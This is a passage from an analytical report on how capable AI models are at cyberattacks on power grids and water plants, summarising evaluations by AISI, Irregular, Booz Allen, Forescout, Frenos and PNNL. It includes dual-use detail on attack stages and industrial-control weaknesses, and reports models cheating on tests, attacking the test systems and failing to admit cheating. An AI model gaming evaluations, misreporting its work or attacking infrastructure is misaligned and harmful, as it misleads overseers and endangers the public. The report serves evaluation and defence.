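### What people can do by hand, and what they have to replace

Manual operation ended the Ukrainian blackouts within hours and kept water flowing in several Minnesota towns in 2026. On a grid, manual operation means sending crews to substations to read the instruments, check that the lines are safe and close the breakers.

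Operating substations by hand requires enough people who know how. Suppose 300 substations each need an hour's work, including the drive. Fifty crews could visit them all in six hours, while ten crews would need 30. Automation lets a utility run unstaffed substations with fewer crews, which saves money but slows recovery when the automation fails. Staff who have never run the equipment manually will also be slower and make more mistakes. ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout cover the testing of black starts and the communications that crews rely on. Those communications may fail during the outage too. In *Business Blackout*, mobile networks begin to fail after several hours, as their batteries run down and their generators run out of fuel.

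Rooftop solar panels are even harder to run by hand, because a grid company can't send a crew to every house. Some small generators of this kind disconnected during the Iberian collapse. Manual control is too slow to stop a cascade that spreads in seconds, as the unconnected shunt reactors showed, but it helps in the hours afterwards.

Crews can't work around a destroyed transformer for long if the grid has no other route for the power. Large transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near cities. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one for its site. Buyers in the United States have recently waited two years or more for some of them. Utilities keep spares, so the length of an outage depends on how many transformers fail at once. If a country had 20 suitable spares and lost 15 transformers, it would mainly have to move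 the heavy spares into place, which might take weeks. If it lost 60 and factories could supply two extra a month, replacing the last 40 would take 20 months.

There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers destroying a large transformer. Zeller says the current surges in an Aurora attack would shorten a transformer's life and could make it fail, but the 2007 test didn't try this. Destroying transformers is probably the most important step for an attacker who wants to keep power off for months, but there is very little public evidence that anyone could do it remotely at many sites.

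### Attacks everywhere at once, and repeated attacks

Every large blackout discussed here left grids outside the affected area working. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, and the rest of Europe was barely affected by the collapse. The area hit in 2003 also had working grids around it, and utilities routinely borrow crews and equipment from each other after storms. An attack on every region at once would take this help away.

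*Business Blackout* says attackers who wanted to black out the whole United States would have to repeat their effort in six more regions. A human team would need several times the staff and money to do that, while an AI could run more copies of itself. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up your best tools on everything. His argument is persuasive for a state with a small stock of exploits that took years to build, but less so for an AI that could find replacements in days. For such an AI, the main drawback of a larger attack would be the higher risk of discovery during preparation.

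An attacker could also strike again during the recovery. Soltan and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted by SecureWorld, that repeated appliance attacks could disrupt a black start and prolong the blackout. Small islands are easier to upset than the full grid. Fifty thousand air conditioners drawing 50 MW would be 10 percent of a 500 MW island, but only about 0.06 percent of the full grid that Huang and colleagues modelled. But the attacker can use appliances only where power and internet access are already back, and operators can reconnect few homes at first.

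To keep the grid down for weeks, such an attacker would have to defeat almost every restart. Suppose each restart takes 16 hours, as in Spain, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of bringing the grid down again each time. The operators would need ten restarts on average (1 ÷ 0.1), so the blackout would last an average of 160 hours, or almost a week. To extend that average to four weeks, the attacker would need a success rate of almost 98 percent.

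Those rates assume that the defenders learn nothing. If the attacker's chance starts at 90 percent but halves after every restart, the average falls to about 2.4 restarts, or 39 hours. Defenders can lower that chance by cutting all remote access, reloading their relays from clean copies, and running the first islands manually. An AI would also adapt, and faster than a human team could, but only through whatever connections remained.

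Past attacks provide little evidence about any of this. In Ukraine, about a year passed between the 2015 and 2016 blackouts, and in Poland the attackers tried a second version of their wiper on the same day, but nobody has publicly documented an attacker repeatedly knocking down a national grid while its operators were restarting it. A sufficiently capable attacker seems able to black out a region the size of Iberia for a day or so, since ordinary faults have already caused a blackout like that. To keep a country dark for weeks, the attacker would have to either defeat nearly every attempt to restore power, even as operators disconnect their networks, or destroy more large equipment than the country can replace.

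## How measured hacking skill grows with better models and more computing

To keep a country's power off for weeks, an AI would have to be a far more capable attacker than any human team on record. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested how well AI models hack, so we can see how quickly the models are improving. Almost all of these tests measure access, the first of the four outcomes, and most use simulated office networks.

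### Puzzles, practice networks and real software

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides a short string of characters, called a flag, in a vulnerable program or website, and the model has to break in to read it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts its puzzles into four levels by the experience a person would need. A data analyst who knows little about security could attempt the easiest, while the hardest usually call for ten or more years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

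Models have moved up these levels quickly. Their success rate on apprentice puzzles, which suit someone with one to three years' experience, rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

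A puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the model knows there is something to find. An intruder in a company's network has to choose which machine to try next and recover when a choice turns out badly. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or repair their own errors. Researchers therefore also use cyber ranges, which are networks built so that a model can attempt a whole intrusion without touching real systems. The most realistic tests use current commercial software in which nobody has planted a flaw.

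### How long a task a model can finish

A puzzle score depends on which puzzles the tester picked. To track progress over time, AISI's researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each puzzle. They timed people on more than a third of the puzzles and asked experts to estimate the rest. They then run a model on all the puzzles and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. In its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The model itself may take more or less time than that.

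In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had dropped to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump.

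The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. An earlier independent analysis, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months on five other sets of tasks. The best models at that time completed six-minute tasks with a 50% success rate.

The estimates for the newest models are much less certain, because AISI has too few long puzzles to test them. Its longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model solves every puzzle in the test, the results can only give a minimum for its horizon.

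Both models did this within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long puzzle every time, and the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

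AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates an office network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to reach a protected database and copy its contents. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to find and exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

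In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly reached the end on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

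A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, so ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer Mythos Preview was much better than the older one. Even if its overall success rate did double, an increase in the success rate at each of the 32 steps from about 96.3 to 98.4 percent would explain it.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI found that the model got stuck in the IT part of the range, so this failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

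That is an advance, since the model had to carry an attack from ordinary computers to the industrial side. But the designers had included a route for it to find. A real plant might have no such route, or the attacker might need a fact that nobody had stored on the network. We can learn more about this from tests on physical controllers than from a simulation.

Neither range had defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It could try every password on every machine without being disconnected. This is equivalent to setting the chance of detection to zero in the earlier calculations about probing a plant. The results therefore apply best to an organisation where nobody is watching for attacks, which describes many small water utilities better than a national grid operator.

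### What more computing buys

A model can do better on the same task if it has more inference compute, the computing it uses while it works. AISI and Irregular jointly tested this on two sets of hacking tasks, allowing 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

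AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of 25 percentage points from using 25 times as many tokens. If the pattern continued, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens to reach 55 percent and about 31 billion to reach 80 percent. At the price AISI gives for running Claude Opus 4.6, roughly $85 per 100 million tokens, reaching 80 percent would cost about $27,000. That is very little for a state that wants to get into a power company, though it is a lot to spend on solving a puzzle. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds that far, and a model may be unable to do some tasks however many tokens it uses.

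A large token budget can go to one long attempt or many short ones. A long attempt lets the model explore, notice its mistakes and go back. Many short attempts help only if they are long enough to have some chance of success. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a thousand attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would probably all have failed. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's puzzles only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens on each.

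The measured growth rate of hacking skill also depends on how much computing the attacker can use. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon doubles every five months at the lower limit, it would double about every three months at the higher one.

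Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. An exploit against a web server either works or doesn't, and the model gets that result within seconds. On HealthBench, a medical test without that kind of feedback, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suspects that extra computing may help less wherever feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

Feedback at the imagined water plant is often all three. To learn which output opens which valve, a model may have to move a valve and wait for a gauge to change, however many tokens it can use. More computing should therefore help an attacker much more with gaining access than with causing a chosen physical effect, unless the attacker has a good simulation of the plant to practise on.

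Long runs are also getting cheaper. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on AISI's tests in July 2026. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far. People who run open-weight models can usually remove their refusals, and no company can cut off access.

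### Breaking into real products

Unlike a cyber range, Irregular's FrontierCyber test has no solution that its designers know in advance, because it uses real phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defences switched on. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular gives the model a goal and a starting point but no hint about where to look. It also sets tripwires to record partial success. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits.

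Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare two of OpenAI's models and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular predicted how hard each challenge would be before running it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
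| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty weren't very good. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so we should be careful about treating the Elite challenges as a limit that models have reached. They may be much harder than the rest, or the next model may solve several.

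GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the test. One was in a widely used database system and could have let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it. Another was in the engine that a common web browser uses to run website code. Irregular had turned off the sandbox, the browser's main barrier between website code and the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

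Databases and browsers get far more scrutiny than most industrial controllers, so a model that can find a new flaw in a database or browser would probably find flaws in a PLC too, if its user had the device or its software to study. An attacker might gain little from new flaws, though, since many plants still run equipment with old, published flaws or with no password.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and there is better evidence of recent progress in exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

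Epoch AI had to measure skill at finding flaws indirectly, by counting the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations made public. In April 2026, the month Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the count was 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if run on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

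### Getting further after getting in

*RangeBench* is a much larger set of practice networks than AISI's, with 1,148 networks of three layers each. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build it automatically from software with published vulnerabilities. The attacker has to break into a machine in the first layer, use it to reach the second, and then do the same for the third, so the researchers can see how many attackers drop out at each layer.

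The best of the four models tested, Kimi-K3, broke into the first layer in 73.8 percent of its runs, reached the second in 64.2 percent and finished the third in 55.7 percent. About 13 percent of its remaining runs failed at each step after the first. For the weakest model, GPT-5.6-Luna, almost half of the runs that broke into the first layer failed to finish the third.

What the researchers told the models beforehand made a bigger difference:

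| What the model knew at the start | Kimi-K3 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The entry address and the goal | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| Also a map of the network | 20.1% | 6.6% |
| Also the services, their published flaws and any passwords needed | 55.7% | 23.5% |

The weakest model with full information did better than the strongest with only a map. This suggests that a moderately capable AI with inside knowledge, perhaps from a stolen inventory or a careless contractor, could be more dangerous to a particular utility than a more capable AI that starts with none. It doesn't prove that intelligence matters less than information, because a more intelligent attacker would find more of that information itself.

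Bigger networks were also harder for the models. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8 to 50.2 percent, and it used 70 percent more actions. They gave every model only one attempt of at most an hour on each task, and they didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results suggest that longer runs would have raised these scores.

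### Tests with some defences

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate zones for office work, administration and research, protected connections between machines, and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The goal was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research zone, and AISI planted no route to that goal. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

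GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

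The result is impressive, but the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and this could have made those passwords much easier to steal. The test also ran without the developer's safeguards against hacking, which would have made the models refuse the same requests from a member of the public.

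Zero Energy also had no security staff and no AI system that could respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

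Both points apply to infrastructure. A large grid operator with people watching its network around the clock would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. A water utility without an IT department may have nobody watching, and its office network is probably less secure than Zero Energy was.

It is much less clear whether AI attackers are getting better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's separate set of evasion tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and its GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, which is no real change. The gap was wider on short tasks that test finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 85 percent. Evasion may be harder to learn because an attacker who gets caught often doesn't find out how. Or the evasion tasks may be a mix of ones both models find easy and ones neither can do yet.

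Other results suggest that some defences no longer hinder models much. Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who may or may not believe a false story. GPT-6 Astra completed 59 percent of its runs, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither GPT-6 Astra's higher score nor its flat evasion result measures how well it would do against people trying to remove it from their network.

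*ZERO-APT* (2026) attempts to build such a test cheaply. It points out that researchers had tried earlier attack agents only on targets that neither detect nor respond to attacks, and it adds an AI defender that reads the machines' activity logs and judges whether an intrusion is under way. In the hardest setting, the defender also has information about the attacker's usual methods. An AI defender is a useful stand-in for a security team, although it can't contact an account's owner to confirm a suspicious login.

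### General ability or training in hacking?

If hacking skill comes mainly from general intelligence, any sufficiently intelligent AI will be a good hacker, whether or not its developer wanted one. If it comes mainly from practice on hacking tasks, developers could limit the skill by leaving those tasks out of training. A superintelligence trained for medicine might then be no better at hacking than a talented amateur until it began to learn how.

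Several facts suggest that hacking skill comes from general ability. Models from different companies have improved at about the same time, and AISI concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the recent gains aren't limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Skill at ordinary programming has also grown at nearly the same rate, with results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, implying a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, compared with AISI's 4.7 months for hacking. And the special model that OpenAI offered to security professionals in August 2026 was a more permissive version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The general model apparently had the skill already, and the main change was that the new version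 refused less.

Training on hacking tasks could still play a large role. AI companies may have trained their general models on thousands of hacking puzzles, which suit training because a computer can check the answers, but they publish little about the tasks they use. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that further training can change a model's scores considerably, although we don't know what that training involved. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test, which would be odd if a single general ability explained all the results.

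Most of the gain probably comes from general skill at programming and at keeping a long task on course, with practice at hacking adding to it. Separating the two cleanly would require comparing two models with the same general training, only one of which had practised hacking. The distinction may matter most in the second stage of an attack on infrastructure, when an attacker who is already inside tries to cause a chosen physical effect. A developer can easily generate a million vulnerable web pages for a model to practise on, but an accurate simulation of a refinery takes much more work. If models need to practise on such simulations, their skill at the second stage could lag well behind their skill at getting in.

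### Models that cheat on the tests

A model can pass a hacking test by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder reports that rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer running the test.

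Undetected cheating would make a model look more skilled than it is. To prevent this, AISI's staff read the records of its published tests, and as far as they know no successful cheat has affected the results. They found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tries to cheat. But a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to spot, so the scores could become least reliable for the most capable models. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem, because models often failed to admit it.

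Some of this cheating is evidence of hacking skill. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. It failed because those systems were well protected. The task's score would have shown only that the model didn't find the flag.

### Extending the curve

Extending the trend towards superintelligence gives very different dates depending on the assumed doubling time. If the time horizon is 2 hours today, it would have to double roughly ten times to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work. That would take between six and seven years at 8 months per doubling, just under four years at 4.7 months, and about two and a half years at 3 months. AISI's own estimates and budgets would justify any of these doubling times, so the forecast depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the AI.

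An AI that could do a year of an expert's work still wouldn't necessarily be a superintelligence. Human hours also stop being a useful unit for tasks that no human could do in any number of hours. Nobody could check an estimate that an attack would take a person a thousand years. METR (2026) similarly says that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

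*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that it is hard to predict from older models' results which additional tasks a new model will solve. The overall success rate may therefore rise steadily while particular abilities appear without warning. On Cooling Tower, for example, no model completed a run until a newer version of one that had just failed completed three.

Past forecasts have mostly been too low. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI says progress in 2026 was faster than it predicted, even though it kept raising its predictions through the year. Doubts about the curve are therefore a poor reason to expect slower progress.

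The curve could also level off, and we might not know why. Percentage scores stop at 100, so a flat line may mean only that the test has become too easy. A flat line well below 100, like the one for evasion, might be a real limit or just a pause between two models. We can tell by building harder tests, but each one takes months, and a model solved Zero Energy before AISI had corrected the settings on its router.

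Even a perfect forecast of these scores would leave out much of what an attack on infrastructure requires. A model might have a time horizon of a year on hacking puzzles and still fail to detect that someone has closed a valve by hand. Most of the tests also measure one model working alone for hours or days, while a superintelligence might run millions of copies for months. Those copies could do far better than any score here indicates, particularly at searching for weak targets, or they could hinder one another by setting off alarms in many networks at once.

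## Tests of AI models on industrial equipment

In 2026, several groups published tests in which AI models planned or carried out attacks on real and simulated industrial equipment. These tests come closer than tests on office networks to showing whether skill at hacking carries over to controlling a physical process.

### From the perimeter to a robotic arm

The most realistic test took place in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, where the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had built a mock factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the mock factory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in separate network zones as in a working plant. The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set.

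InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, says Booz Allen gave two advanced models only general directions and the address ranges of the networks. The models had no source code, engineering documents or specialist guidance. After breaking through the perimeter, one model needed little more than 16 minutes to start acting inside the control zone.

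The models had to stop for human approval before every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. It isn't clear whether the 16 minutes include the time spent waiting for approval. The rule may also have made the models look more careful than they were, because someone who knew the laboratory could have rejected a command that was likely to break something.

In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's safety zones and limits of movement, and moved it. Moving the arm was the model's goal, so this counts as a chosen physical effect, but a very simple one, like warming a supermarket refrigerator. Making the arm spoil a batch of parts without inspectors noticing would take far more knowledge of the factory.

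The test of the SCADA system is more worrying. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' interface, so nothing changed on their screens. It then worked out which version the control room was using and took over the whole display. It also found that one SCADA gateway had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. The model observed that it could "make the operator screens lie" while sending commands to those controllers.

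Stuxnet's developers needed the same combination at Natanz. But as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, the model only inferred that it could do this, and the test doesn't prove that false readings would have deceived a real operator. An operator would notice a full-screen takeover immediately. To avoid raising suspicion, the model would have had to know what normal readings looked like and how they should change after each command.

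Perhaps the best sign of insight came when a model noticed that a protective relay, which nobody had told it about, kept trying to contact another device that never responded. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an attacker might pose as the missing device. Help Net Security describes this as a possible way to control the relay, not as something the model carried out.

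### What slowed the models down

Firewalls, separate network zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. If that setting is a physical switch on the motor's panel, as it is on many machines, even a superintelligence would need someone to turn it. In other cases, the models tried a different method or found another way in.

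The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which often accept commands without checking who sent them. A skilled engineer could have done the same. Help Net Security says the main difference was speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Dragos drew a similar conclusion from a real intrusion in Mexico that targeted a water utility's controls.

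Better passwords would therefore have blocked some of the routes the models used. But attacks like these are hard to detect. InfoCom reports that the models became less conspicuous when they used ordinary industrial protocols and connections that the network already trusted, so a defender looking for strange software might find none.

The score of eight out of eight is also weak evidence of reliability, because it counts the objectives that the models reached, not how often they succeeded. A model that succeeds once in three attempts can reach every objective if it has enough attempts, but an attacker on a real network might get only one. Booz Allen calls its results preliminary and says the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's layout, equipment and engineering safeguards.

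### Taking over a controller without a password

Attackers usually don't need to exploit a flaw in a PLC that already accepts their commands. But an exploit can give them finer control, including over safety logic, according to the security company Forescout. In earlier research, its staff used an exploit in a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. That took a great deal of expertise. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on 1 September that Forescout's research team, Vedere Labs, had tested whether AI could supply some of that expertise.

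The task was to adapt a working exploit for one WAGO controller to a similar one. The researchers already had the exploit, the second controller and its firmware. The exploit used a flaw that Forescout had discovered years earlier. Anthropic's Claude models could use analysis tools and test their code on the real device, but they had no source code and no way to watch what was happening inside the device.

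Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the second controller, but taking control of it was much harder. The model followed false leads and analysed unrelated code, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text it could handle. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the part of the software that contained the flaw, and helped it decode other parts. It then worked out why the earlier attempts had failed. This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the exploit worked, the model took 12 minutes to produce two harmless programs that proved it had control.

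Next, Forescout asked the model for a program that would let someone keep sending commands to the controller remotely. While testing one version, the model wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and destroyed the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller.

A failed attempt on a controller can destroy the device and end the attack, while a failed attempt on a web server usually wastes only a few seconds. Suppose an attacker needs 20 trials, each with a 5 percent chance of destroying the device. In the attacker's own workshop, this would mean buying about one replacement on average. On the victim's only controller, the chance of getting through all 20 trials would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. An attacker who only wanted disruption would have less reason to avoid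 destroying the controller, since the attackers in Poland were trying to do exactly that.

A better model might avoid such mistakes and need less help. Opus 4.6 was already behind the best models when Forescout published its results. Forescout's view of the danger has also changed quickly. In 2025 it tested more than 50 models and concluded that AI hacking was "not a current threat", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can't Hack It—Yet* (2025).

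If adapting the exploit to each of 100 related controllers cost as much in computing as this one did, the total would be about $54,000, which a state could easily afford. If each also took a researcher five days, the work would take 500 days of skilled labor. A more independent AI would mainly save researchers' time, which could make it practical to attack many types of controller that nobody bothers with today.

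### Plans built from supplied facts

An attacker who controls a device still needs to know what to do with it. The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, including water treatment and power distribution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an article in Italian, gives the individual scores.

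| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Most of the study's 16,980 tests were small. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the total down into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The scores in the table are therefore based on an average of about 250 plans per model, which is more than enough to distinguish a score of 90 percent from one of 30 percent.

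Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a working sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the plan would have reached the goal. Having this information spared the models much of the work that makes the second stage of an industrial attack slow, such as matching addresses to equipment, which was needed on Green and colleagues' rig.

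We don't know how far the scores would fall if the models had to find the facts themselves. On RangeBench's office networks, models did far worse when they started with only an entry address and a goal. The drop could be larger at a plant, where some of the facts may not be on the network.

Even with the facts supplied, some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. At the imagined water plant, such a plan might start from the engineer's laptop without explaining how the attacker would get into it. An experienced hacker could perhaps fill in the missing step, but an AI working alone might not realise it was missing until the attack failed.

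The gap between the three best frontier models and the other three is surprisingly wide. The weaker three may have been worse at planning or refused some requests. A refusal would not show what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Without the models' names, outsiders can't check either explanation.

A model with a low score can still be dangerous to defenders, because an attacker can run it repeatedly. Frenos distinguishes between the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once and the share of attempts that succeeded. If a model succeeds in 17.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one good plan (1 − 0.821^10). The attacker would then have to recognise the good plan. Frenos could do that with its simulation, but an attacker would need a simulation that matched the real plant.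 Retrying also wouldn't help if the model kept failing on the same paths.

Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup, and that the models could have done better with software that gave them more context and feedback.

### Rebuilding a known attack on a water plant

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, gave an AI system even more of the answer. They were working with Anthropic to help defenders, who often receive only a written account of an attack and must recreate it to test whether their protections would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes the system, called ALOHA, which turns a plain-English account into a working attack sequence.

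The team tested ALOHA on a model of a water treatment plant that PNNL runs for CISA. ALOHA rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, compared with an estimated several weeks for people. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the work took place in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, and PNNL's researchers had written some of the tools in advance. When one of these tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique.

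This persistence is useful, but someone else had already decided what the attack should do and in what order. The published accounts also don't describe what happened to the plant's simulated water. The test is good evidence that AI can speed up the computer work in a long attack, but weak evidence that it can devise a new way to harm a plant.

But some attackers may only need to reuse a known attack. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, PNNL researcher Kristopher Willis gave another example, involving the leaked 30- or 40-page manual of the ransomware operation Conti. He said a person needed 20 to 30 days to turn the manual into working tests, while ALOHA needed about an hour, even though the English translation contained wrong commands.

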